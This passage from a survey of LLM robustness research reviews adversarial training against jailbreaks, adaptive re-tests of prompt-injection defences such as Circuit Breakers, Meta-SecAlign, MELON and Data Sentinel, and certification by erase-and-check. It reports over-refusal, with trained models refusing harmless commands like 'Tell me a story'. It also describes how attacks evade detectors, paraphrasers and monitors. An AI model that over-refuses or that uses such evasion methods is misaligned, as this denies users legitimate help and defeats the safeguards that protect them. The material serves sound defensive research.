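For each example, ten gradient steps take ten forward and ten backward passes through the model, while the five GCG steps in R2D2 take 2,570 passes. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 needs 299 times as many passes over a whole training run. They assume 2,000 R2D2 updates with 256 examples each, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500 updates with eight attacks each. With those settings, R2D2's search needs about 10 million passes, roughly 19 times CAPO's total.

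Running times still differ by a factor of more than 100. CAT's 780 updates take about 42 minutes on one A100, at 3.2 seconds each, while R2D2 takes 128 processor-hours. Part of this difference may have other causes, since CAT trains only small matrices added to the model (a technique called LoRA) and stores the rest of the weights at low precision.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests from *HarmBench* with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, an evolutionary search for readable jailbreaks. PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against Zephyr trained with CAT and on 40% against Zephyr trained with R2D2. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, resisted all three attacks on every request after training with CAPO. But PAIR often succeeded against the versions of Phi-3-mini and Mistral trained with CAT.

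In a control experiment, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Google's Gemma with the CAPO loss but without perturbing the embeddings. The model gained no robustness, which supports the view that the attacks matter. Goodfellow and colleagues had similarly found that training image classifiers on random noise hardly helped. Using a one-step attack during training made language models about as robust as using ten steps, with slightly more damage to usefulness, whereas Mądry and colleagues had seen image classifiers overfit to one-step attacks.

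Xhonneux and colleagues also compared versions of Gemma and found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss that GCG reached. They suggest that embedding attacks, which need less compute, could partly replace GCG in testing. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because the reported significance level is consistent with a sample of only four versions.

### Attacks on internal activations

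A language model passes its embeddings through a stack of layers, each of which turns the vectors it receives into new ones, called activations. Latent adversarial training attacks those. In the targeted version, which Sheshadri and colleagues published in 2024, the inner step picks a layer with activations $h$ and replaces them with

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\frac{v}{\|v\|_2}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the attack and the search chooses the direction $v$ that makes a fixed harmful reply most likely. The outer step trains the model to refuse anyway. Users cannot edit activations, so the perturbation stands in for the internal state that a successful jailbreak might produce, and the search doesn't have to find the jailbreak itself.

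In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed target makes the training too narrow. Real jailbreaks lead to role-play, program code or answers in another language, but a perturbation that aims at one kind of reply mostly produces plain compliance. Their method drops the target and searches for 64 directions at once. It adds each direction $v_k$ to the activations at layer 10 and measures the average change $c_k$ at layer 20 over a batch of harmful requests. It then adjusts the directions to maximise the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix $C = [c_1, \dots, c_{64}]$.

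Maximizing the nuclear norm favors changes that are large and different from one another. For two directions that each cause a change of length 1, the norm is $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.4, if the changes are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular. The outer step trains the model to refuse harmful requests under all the directions. It also keeps the model's predictions on harmless requests close to the original model's, even with the perturbation in place.

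Chen, Wang and colleagues compared this method with four earlier kinds of latent training on three models. Their grader, StrongREJECT, scores how far each reply complies with a harmful request. The attack columns below give its average score out of 100, not an attack success rate. The CodeChameleon attack wraps an encoded request in a programming task.

| Model | Latent training | GCG | TAP | CodeChameleon | Harmless requests refused |
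|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 49.9 | 34.3 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Targeted | 6.9 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Target-free | 1.3 | 11.6 | 6.3 | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 29.8 | 21.2 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Targeted | 4.5 | 7.8 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Target-free | 2.2 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 63.3 | 65.5 | 25.9 | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Targeted | 9.7 | 19.3 | 22.8 | 4.7% |
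| Mistral-7B | Target-free | 3.2 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 4.2% |

Targeted training did little to lower CodeChameleon's score, and the other three earlier methods lowered it by a few points at most. The target-free method cut the score by about two thirds without training on any examples of this kind of attack. Some of the method's directions produced code, and others produced role-play or foreign languages.

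A further experiment on Qwen2.5-7B supports the explanation that variety matters. Training without perturbation gave the lowest training loss but left the model most vulnerable. Training against one targeted direction helped somewhat, and training against the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions worked as well as training against all 512.

The search is also fast because it works on all the directions in parallel. It takes 0.012 seconds per direction, compared with 0.85 seconds for targeted training, but needs about 64 times the memory for activations. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out that all these methods are limited because adding a vector explores only straight lines around the model's normal states, and real jailbreaks probably don't stay on those lines.

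### Mixing and weighting attacks

MixAT (Dékány and colleagues, 2025) trains on both perturbed embeddings and rewritten prompts, which cover changes of wording that lie outside a small region around the original embeddings. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, tested a released MixAT version of Zephyr on 40 *HarmBench* requests. The average attack success rate across direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG was 1.25%, compared with 85.6% for the original model and 5% for a released CAT version. The MixAT model still answered 39 of 40 harmless requests, and its running time is comparable to CAT's.

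Zhang and colleagues changed how training combines the losses from different attacks. CAT, CAPO and MixAT take a plain average, in which a few dangerous attacks can disappear among many weak ones. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average over a batch of $B$ attacks with

$$\tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} e^{L_i/\tau}\Big), \qquad \text{so attack } i \text{ gets the weight } \; w_i = \frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}}$$

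where $L_i$ is the loss on attack $i$. Suppose four attacks have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3. A plain average gives the last one a weight of 25%. With $\tau = 10$ it gets 29%, and with $\tau = 1$ it gets 71%. The formula comes from asking for the worst average loss under any reweighting of the batch that stays within a set distance of equal weights. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory. In the most effective version, the program solves for the best $\tau$ again at every update.

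On Mistral-7B, this version cut the average attack success rate after CAPO from 44.1% to 20.6%, while the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 97.5% to 95%. The results depend heavily on $\tau$. When Zhang and colleagues held it near 5, the success rate was 53.6%, higher than with a plain average. Models that were already robust had little room to improve. For MixAT on Zephyr, the rate fell from 1.25% to zero, which amounts to one fewer success in 40 direct requests and a 2.5-point drop under human jailbreaks.

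### The cost in helpfulness

A low attack success rate means little without a measure of over-refusal. Mazeika and colleagues reported that R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, slightly below the 6.5 scored by a standard chat version of Mistral. But Xhonneux and colleagues later found that R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" and complied with "Could you please tell me a story?" The harmful requests in its training data were nearly all commands, so the model had evidently learned to refuse requests based on their grammar as well as their content.

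Standard tests had missed this for a second reason. Chat models use a template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's message begins and ends. Researchers usually test safety with the template and test knowledge with multiple-choice questions without it. A model that refuses most requests in conversation can do well on both tests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore wrote 40 harmless commands, gave them to each model using its template and counted the refusals by hand. Their own models refused far fewer than the R2D2 model.

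Zhang and colleagues used the same 40 harmless commands and found that models sometimes answered fewer of them again as robustness increased. On Zephyr, the version of WARDEN that solves for $\tau$ lowered CAPO's average attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless commands that the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Llama-3-8B, another version of WARDEN stopped every attack, but the model answered only 65% of the harmless commands. Zhang and colleagues discuss this loss but not the larger one on Zephyr.

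The harmless requests in the table of latent training methods come from OR-Bench, a set of requests that resemble harmful ones. Targeted training raised Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on these requests from 10% to 38%, while the target-free method raised it to 19.5%. Target-free training included 1,000 other OR-Bench requests, so the resulting model's refusal rate could be higher on other kinds of borderline requests.

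Adversarial training does damage beyond causing refusals. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) had a judge model compare each tested model's answers to ordinary requests with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins, corrected for the length of its answers. They also ran six attacks on 100 harmful requests, making five attempts with each attack prompt, and reported the share of attempts that succeeded.

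They tested CAT and a variant of their own, ER-CAT, which adds a penalty on the embedding matrix. This matrix holds the embeddings of all tokens, and its singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. The extra term is

$$\beta\sum_i (\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average singular value. It discourages the matrix from stretching some directions much more than others. Fu and Wang derived it from a theorem about simplified models, which also explains why embedding training transfers to text. Each cell below gives the percentage for the original model, then after CAT, then after ER-CAT.

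| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0 | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2 | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6 | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8 | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6 | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1 |
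| Gemma-2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6 | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4 |

CAT made every model in the table more robust to both attacks and worse at ordinary requests. The win rate of Mistral-7B fell by 75 points. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that another version of Mistral-7B answered all 40 harmless commands after CAT and lost less than one point on a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The two groups used different training settings, so the models aren't strictly comparable. Also, a poor answer can still count as compliance, so a drop in answer quality would show up only in the win rate.

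ER-CAT nearly doubled CAT's win rates on Vicuna and Mistral, but attacks succeeded somewhat more often. On Llama-2 it was more robust than CAT and about as useful. On Llama-3.1 it lowered the win rate by 16 points more than CAT had. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new penalty, because Fu and Wang also gave the adversarial terms a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT. A lower weight would by itself tend to make a model more useful and less robust, which is the pattern on Vicuna and Mistral. ER-CAT took 100 to 200 seconds longer than CAT, which took 13 to 17 minutes on the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

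The balance between robustness and usefulness depends largely on the training settings. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with different values of $\epsilon$ and $\beta$. At one extreme the model was very robust but useless, and at the other it was slightly more useful than the original but less robust. One method is better than another only if it gives more robustness at equal usefulness, or more usefulness at equal robustness. Comparing a single model per method, each trained with settings chosen by a different group, rarely shows which method is better.

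### Test attacks that resemble the training attacks

The away term in R2D2 and CAT lowers the probability of a harmful opening, the same probability that GCG tries to raise. Mazeika and colleagues found that GCG could no longer reach a low loss against the R2D2 model. Few harmful inputs may have remained, or many may have remained but the probability of that opening no longer helped GCG find them, much as obfuscated gradients hid the weaknesses of image defences. Standard GCG cannot distinguish these cases, but an attack with a different objective could.

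On Qwen2.5-7B, the four earlier latent training methods reduced the GCG score from 50 to between 4 and 7, but reduced the CodeChameleon score only from 23 to 19 or 20. Testing only with GCG would have suggested that latent training removed most of the danger. The target-free method did well against both attacks, but it might do worse against attacks that weren't tested. Zhang and colleagues left out PAIR and TAP, against which R2D2 had gained least.

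Xhonneux and colleagues trained on one part of *HarmBench* and tested on another, so the test requests were new but similar in style to the training requests. When they phrased harmful requests politely instead of as commands, the R2D2 model complied, and they saw the same weakness in their own models in informal chats. Neither result required a search for attack prompts. CAT does not train against this kind of change. A polite rewording adds and replaces tokens, whereas CAT only shifts the embeddings of existing tokens, by at most a tenth of each embedding's length. A shift that small probably never reaches another token's embedding.

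For this reason, a low training loss gives no bound on robustness to text attacks, even if the inner search finds the true maximum. The set $S(x)$ used in training hardly overlaps with the set that a real attacker can use. These experiments suggest that robustness in one often carries over to the other, but only tests with text can show how far.

Most of those tests are small. With 40 requests, each one counts for 2.5 percentage points, and zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Retraining adds more uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues tested the released CAT version of Llama-3-8B and a version they trained themselves with the public code. GCG succeeded on 2.5% of requests against the released model and 22.5% against theirs. The released model answered 85% of harmless commands, and theirs answered 100%. These differences between two runs of nominally the same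 method are larger than many of the improvements reported for newer methods.

Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the resources to train models of 70 billion parameters or more, and the later studies also used models of 8 billion or fewer. Mazeika and colleagues found no relation between size and robustness within six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but those models had only ordinary safety training. These experiments therefore don't show whether adversarial training reduces usefulness less in larger models, and that evidence has to come from developers who train production models through self-play.

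## Defences re-tested with attacks adapted to them

Researchers who publish a defence usually choose the attacks that test it, often ones that others wrote for undefended models. In a re-test, other researchers adapt the attack to the defence and measure the attack success rate again. If it rises, the original test's upper bound on robustness was too high.

### Circuit Breakers in 2024

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed a defence that interrupts a model as it begins to produce harmful output by training it to disrupt the internal representations behind such output. In one of their tests, an attack that could change the input's embeddings without limit succeeded on 15.7% of harmful requests against a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and 9.6% against Llama-3-8B. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust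 Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found these figures suspiciously low because earlier work in other fields suggests that unlimited attacks of this kind should always succeed.

They made three changes to the attack. The original was very sensitive to its step size, so they switched to an optimiser that uses only the sign of the gradient. They also started the search from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of identical letters. With these two changes, the attack succeeded on 57.2% of requests against Mistral and 51.7% against Llama. Finally, they sampled a reply every five steps, for 20 replies per request, and counted a request as broken if any reply was harmful. The success rate rose to 100% on both models, without any tuning.

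The same attack also reached a 100% success rate on three models without Circuit Breakers, so this result doesn't show that the defence made anything worse. Schwinn and Geisler call the attack unrealistically strong for proprietary models, whose users can send only text, and recommend it mainly as a sanity check. Their result left open whether a text-only attack could defeat Circuit Breakers. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a post from the same year, reports that the defence increased over-refusal, raising the share of harmless test prompts that the model refused from 4% to 38.5%.

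### Eight defences for agents

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, re-tested eight defences on 100 cases from InjecAgent, using agents built on Vicuna-7B and Llama-3 8B. They assumed white-box access to both the agent and the defence. Most of their attacks are versions of GCG, each modified to defeat a particular defence mechanism.

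Against a detector, the injected text has to steer the agent and also look harmless. Zhan and colleagues therefore minimised two losses at once:

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{attack}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{detect}}$$

Here $L_{\text{attack}}$ falls as the agent becomes more likely to call the attacker's tool, $L_{\text{detect}}$ falls as the detector becomes more likely to let the text through, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. A fine-tuned detector caught 61% of plain injections, but only 1% of the optimised ones aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent.

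Another defence paraphrases incoming text, which garbles the odd token sequences that GCG produces. The adapted attack first finds a string that hijacks the agent, then a second string that makes the paraphraser reproduce the first one intact. On the Llama agent, ordinary GCG strings succeeded against paraphrasing in 8% of cases, and the two-stage attack succeeded in 54%. A third defence blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. Zhan and colleagues attacked it with a search that builds a more natural string from left to right, which raised success from 22% to 61%.

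For every defence they tested, Zhan and colleagues found an attack that succeeded in more than half of cases. One of the defences was adversarial fine-tuning, which had cut the success rate of plain injections against the Vicuna agent from 56% to 12%. However, they had built its training set from injections that the agent already resisted, so the result is little evidence of how well training on successful attacks would work.

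### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* covers more defences and stronger models. Nasr and colleagues selected twelve defences of four kinds:

- Prompting defences change the prompt but not the model. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell where it came from, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request at the end, and RPO adds an optimised prompt meant to block jailbreaks.
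- Training defences change the weights. These are Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign.
- Filters are separate models that classify text as safe or unsafe. The study includes Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences rely on something hidden from the attacker. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text, and flags the text if the word doesn't come back. MELON runs the agent again with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the data.

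All the attackers use the same loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating. Nasr and colleagues used gradient search only on RPO. They used a reinforcement-learning attacker against RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. This attacker reads the methodology section of the defence's paper, then makes five attempts at a case, receiving the reply and a score after each. It runs 32 such sessions per case and updates its weights from the results. They tested the remaining eight defences with an evolutionary search of up to 800 queries per case, on 80 cases from the AgentDojo benchmark. Human attackers competed for $20,000 in prizes on 40 AgentDojo challenges, some of which the search also attempted.

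The table gives results for the seven defences that Nasr and colleagues added to Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo. The fixed attack is a single template supplied with the benchmark. The fourth column gives results for the same search against GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack never succeeded on that model, with or without a defence.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini | Search, Gemini | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Harmless tasks completed, Gemini |
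|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Reinforcement learning broke RPO on 98% of requests, and gradient search broke it on 96%. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker had to make a model perform a different task from the one the user had set, without alerting the detector. The attacker subtly redefined the user's task, so the detector still repeated its secret word. This evaded detection every time, and the model did the substituted task about as accurately as an undefended model.

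Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases on Llama-3.3-70B when it had no information about the defence. When they gave the search full knowledge of MELON's design, it quickly found instructions that take effect during the user's real task but not in MELON's second run, and success rose to 95%.

They conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, but their results for GPT-5 Mini support this less clearly, since Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. They expect that running several searches in parallel on each case would raise the success rates on this model, which is plausible because results vary a lot between runs.

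Together, the human competitors beat every challenge. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios that the search had also tried. The best succeeded in 75%, compared with 69% for the search, and the other two did worse than the search, so much of the human advantage came from having many competitors. The competition's success rates don't measure how much a defence helps, because competitors chose what to submit and when to stop. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded against Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. Spotlighting is unlikely to have helped attackers, given those choices and the fact that this comparison used a single pairing of user task and attack goal.

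### The defences trained on attacks

StruQ separates the user's instruction from the data with reserved markers and trains the model to follow only the instruction. Its standard test is whether injected text can make the model print a fixed phrase. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in every case, mostly by imitating a message from the system's operator. It also learned to repeat the phrase many times, which scored well because language models tend to echo repetition, but was not evidence of a weakness in StruQ. Nasr and colleagues excluded such tricks through manual checks.

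Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, trained the larger Meta-SecAlign model from Llama-3.3-70B. They took ordinary questions with accompanying data, inserted an unrelated instruction into the data, and taught the model to prefer an answer to the user's question over a response to the inserted instruction. In 90% of the training examples, the instruction is at the beginning or end of the data. The other 10% add a fake reply before the instruction, so that the user's task looks finished.

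Meta-SecAlign's published attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2%, but the evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 96% of cases. The result isn't specific to that search, since PISmith, a trained attacker from 2026, later succeeded in 87% of single attempts against the smaller version of Meta-SecAlign.

Nasr and colleagues say that Meta-SecAlign provides "essentially no protection against adaptive adversaries", although it did slow the search down. Successful searches needed a median of 37 queries against Meta-SecAlign and 14 against the original Llama model. The search succeeded in every case against the original model.

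Against Circuit Breakers, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded on 100% of *HarmBench* requests. Because the attacker could change only the text, this result settled the question that Schwinn and Geisler had left open. The attacker had more than ordinary black-box access, however, because its score depended partly on the probabilities the model assigned to harmful target text.

### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

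A low success rate on a static attack set is weak evidence that a defence works, although a high rate does show that it fails. In this re-test, AgentDojo's fixed template succeeded 5% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 35% against the model it came from, but under search the rates rose to 96% and 100%. With Gemini, the template had a 0% success rate against both MELON and PIGuard, yet search succeeded 18 percentage points more often against MELON than against PIGuard.

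Nasr and colleagues argue that low attack success rates on public benchmarks are misleading because the attack sets are small and a defence can easily overfit to them. In most machine learning, an overfitted model is still useful because many future inputs resemble its training data, but attackers look for inputs that don't. Nasr and colleagues add that defences with near-zero attack success rates on these benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

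In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a benchmark in which an attacker model sees each of the target's replies and changes its approach over several rounds. When they counted only the attacker's first message, which it writes without any information about the target, the success rate was between 0% and 1%.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, repeated the comparison with seven defences of the same four kinds on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The success rate of the strongest attack on each defence averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The true gap is probably smaller, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases.

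### Whether the search has to run during training

Nasr and colleagues explain why the trained defences failed by comparing them with image classifiers. Training on precomputed or weak perturbations left classifiers open to adaptive attacks. Classifiers became robust when their developers searched for the worst perturbation during training, as Mądry and colleagues did, but only against the kinds of perturbation included in the search.

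For language models, the results for the twelve defences are good evidence about training on a fixed set of attacks, but very little evidence about training that searches for new attacks as it runs. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign trained models on simple prompt injections, and both failed. Circuit Breakers doesn't fit the fixed-training-set explanation well, because Zou and colleagues presented it as an alternative to adversarial training. The study includes no model trained with R2D2, CAT or MixAT, which update their attacks as the model's weights change, so it is unknown whether those methods would survive the same attackers.

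The developers of two other defences in the study did search for attacks. Data Sentinel fine-tunes its detector with a minimax objective, which has the same form as adversarial training, and RPO optimises its prompt against automated attacks as well as old ones. Both defences failed, but this is weak evidence about CAT or R2D2 because neither defence changes the weights of the model that does the user's work. The failures do suggest that searching during development helps little if the search covers too few kinds of attack.

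He and colleagues tested this idea by using RL-Hammer, a reinforcement-learning attacker, to generate injections against Qwen3-4B. They added these to a set of fixed injections and fine-tuned the model to behave safely on all of them. The new injections clustered around two templates. Training on them lowered the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the success rate of one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. An evolutionary search still succeeded in 40% of cases, down from 57.5% before training.

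Their own defence, RETA, makes two changes. It rewards the attacker for strategies that its earlier attacks don't cover, and it trains the defended model to reason, before each tool call, about whether the call follows from the user's request. The model checks against that request because the attacker can't alter it, however the injection is disguised. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases, and the average success rates on the two models tested were 2.9% and 3.8%.

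The reasoning may account for much of this gain. When He and colleagues added it to the fine-tuned model from their earlier experiment, the success rate of unseen fixed attacks fell from 19.6% to 4.2%, and that of the evolutionary search fell from 40% to 27.5%. The evidence that variety helped is weaker. In a separate comparison, an attack kept out of training succeeded in 20% of cases after the last phase of training with the variety reward, and in 25% without it.

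RETA generates all its attacks against a frozen, undefended model and then trains on the collection, so the attacks don't adapt to the defence during training. If its low attack success rates hold up, searching for new attacks during training may matter less for language models than it did for image classifiers, provided the collection is varied enough. But RETA's developers chose the six attacks themselves, as did the developers of the twelve defences that were later broken.

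### Objections to the re-tests

Nasr and colleagues, who assume an attacker with ample computing power, argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it within a day. Others value a defence that only makes attacks harder. In a discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, one commenter wrote that it would be a very strong result if GCG needed four times as many runs per success against a defended model.

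Successful searches on AgentDojo took a median of only 13 to 46 queries against the Gemini configurations in the table, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. The test favoured the attacker more through the feedback it provided than through the number of queries it allowed. The search used the agent's responses and, for filters, the detector's confidence score. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page usually sees neither, unless they can run their own copy of the system.

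A second objection is that the re-tests mostly attacked defences one at a time. Zhan and colleagues list this among their limitations, and *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that detectors that use unrelated signals are harder to evade together than one stronger detector. Suppose 10% of injected texts get past one detector and 10% past another. If the two fail independently, only 1% get past both. But an attacker who sees both verdicts can search for texts that get past both, much as Zhan and colleagues did with their joint loss.

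Nasr and colleagues also tested combined defences by running Meta-SecAlign behind each filter. With PIGuard in front, the search succeeded in 64% of cases, down from 96% for Meta-SecAlign alone. PIGuard in front of the original Llama model gave 61%, so Meta-SecAlign's training did not lower the success rate when PIGuard was present, although it raised the median number of queries from 45 to 93. Meta-SecAlign with PIGuard completed only 38% of harmless tasks, compared with 73% for Meta-SecAlign alone.

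Defences that fail against a determined attacker can still stop a careless one, as Nasr and colleagues accept for detectors. Meta-SecAlign is a better example. It greatly reduced the success of the fixed template and completed more harmless tasks than the original model, 73% against 57%. That is a useful gain if most real attackers copy known texts. PIGuard stopped the template completely on Gemini, but the agent lost nearly half of its useful work.

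The re-tests also leave out defences that limit what an agent can do even when the model follows an injected instruction. Nasr and colleagues excluded "plan-then-execute" systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent sets its plan before it reads untrusted data. In most of their test cases, injected text could not have changed the plan, so the attack was bound to fail. They note that such systems suit only some tasks.

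*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compares defences inside and outside the model. Its adaptive attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract planted secrets from nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. Output filtering, in which ordinary program code checks each reply before the user sees it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts. A planted secret is probably much easier for code to detect than a harmful answer or an unwanted payment.

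### What defence developers changed

In the 2026 revision of *Meta-SecAlign*, a GCG attack adapted to the model succeeded in 47.1% of cases against the 70-billion-parameter version, compared with 98.1% against the undefended model. Chen and colleagues cite the re-test by Nasr and colleagues, concede that the model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks", and describe prompt injection as unsolved. The model is still trained only on simple fixed injections, although *SecAlign* (2024), which describes the earlier version of the method, had already suggested optimising the injections against the model at every training step. Some of the same researchers have since developed SecPO, a form of adversarial training for prompt injection. OpenAI trains its production models by self-play against an attacker that keeps learning.

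Other developers now train an attacker as part of the evaluation. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes a separate reinforcement-learning attacker for each model tested, including the undefended one. This makes the comparison fairer than testing every model with attacks fitted to the undefended one, because each attacker can exploit its own target's weaknesses.

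*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a similar protocol for systems that restrict an agent's actions. The attacker knows the security policy and optimises text against the deployed monitor. They may also forge the labels that record where data came from, or try to persuade the user to approve a harmful action. Testers report how often attacks succeed, how much useful work the agent still completes, and how often it has to ask the user for approval.

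## Certificates for text inputs and how they are computed

A certificate, unlike a re-test, must cover every input in the allowed set $S(x)$, which is far too large to check one by one. Researchers avoid checking every input by deleting parts of the original until any attack must be gone, or by taking a vote over many randomly altered copies.

Certificates also differ in what they cover. For a classifier, a certificate covers a label, such as "positive" for a film review. For a detector, it usually covers only the flagging of harmful prompts. For generated text, it covers the reply the user reads, which is the hardest of the three to certify.

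### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, a procedure that uses a safety filter to label prompts harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then removes up to $d$ tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter again after each removal. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, erase-and-check labels the original prompt harmful.

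To prove this, suppose an attacker appends a suffix of at most $d$ tokens to a harmful prompt $P$. One of the versions the procedure tests is then $P$ itself, without the suffix. So the procedure flags the attacked prompt whenever the filter flags $P$, and its detection rate under attack cannot fall below the filter's rate on clean harmful prompts.

To compute the certificate, the defender only has to run the filter on clean harmful prompts. Llama 2, instructed to act as a filter, flagged 92% of 520 such prompts. DistilBERT, a small text classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, flagged all 120 of its test prompts. These rates hold for every suffix of up to $d$ tokens. The certificate does not cover the filter used alone. When Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack DistilBERT directly, 20-token suffixes made it label every harmful prompt safe.

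For suffixes, the procedure needs at most $d+1$ filter calls. The number of calls rises steeply if the attacker may put tokens elsewhere, because the procedure must then try every place they could be. The table lists the number of calls for an input of $n = 50$ tokens.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Growth in calls | Calls needed |
|---|---|---|
| At the end, up to 20 | $d$ | 21 |
| In one block anywhere, up to 20 | $nd$ | 811 |
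| Scattered, up to 3 | $n^d$ | 20,876 |
| Scattered, up to 6 | $n^d$ | about 18 million |

Even with the small classifier, checking a harmless prompt for up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds on average.

More calls also cause more false alarms, because a harmless prompt passes only if the filter accepts every version of it. Erasing tokens from the end of "How do I shoot a film at night?" eventually leaves "How do I shoot", which the filter may flag. If each call had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 21 calls would flag 19% of harmless prompts. In practice the errors overlap. When checking for suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the procedure wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 2% with DistilBERT, whose training data included shortened harmless prompts. ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts used in the test, and real questions about dangerous subjects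 might produce more false alarms.

A faster version runs the filter on the whole prompt and a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It detected more than 90% of harmful prompts with GCG suffixes, but Kumar and colleagues claim no certificate for it. The proof would guarantee a detection rate of only about 30%, because the random sample includes the exact original request only 30% of the time. The other detections probably came from shortened prompts that kept a few suffix tokens or lost a few tokens of the request. A stronger attack might get such prompts past the filter.

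Erase-and-check certifies a detector, and only against attempts to make harmful prompts look safe. The certificate does not cover the 8% of harmful prompts that Llama 2 missed even without adversarial tokens. It also does not cover reworded requests, because erasing tokens does not restore the original wording.

### Smoothing with synonyms and masks

Early certificates for text classifiers used interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each layer of a network could produce under any permitted change of words. These ranges become very loose in deep networks, so the method did not scale to models such as BERT, a widely used text classifier from 2018. Randomized smoothing, by contrast, needs only the model's outputs. Cohen and colleagues had used it on images by adding random noise to pixels, but words need a different kind of noise.

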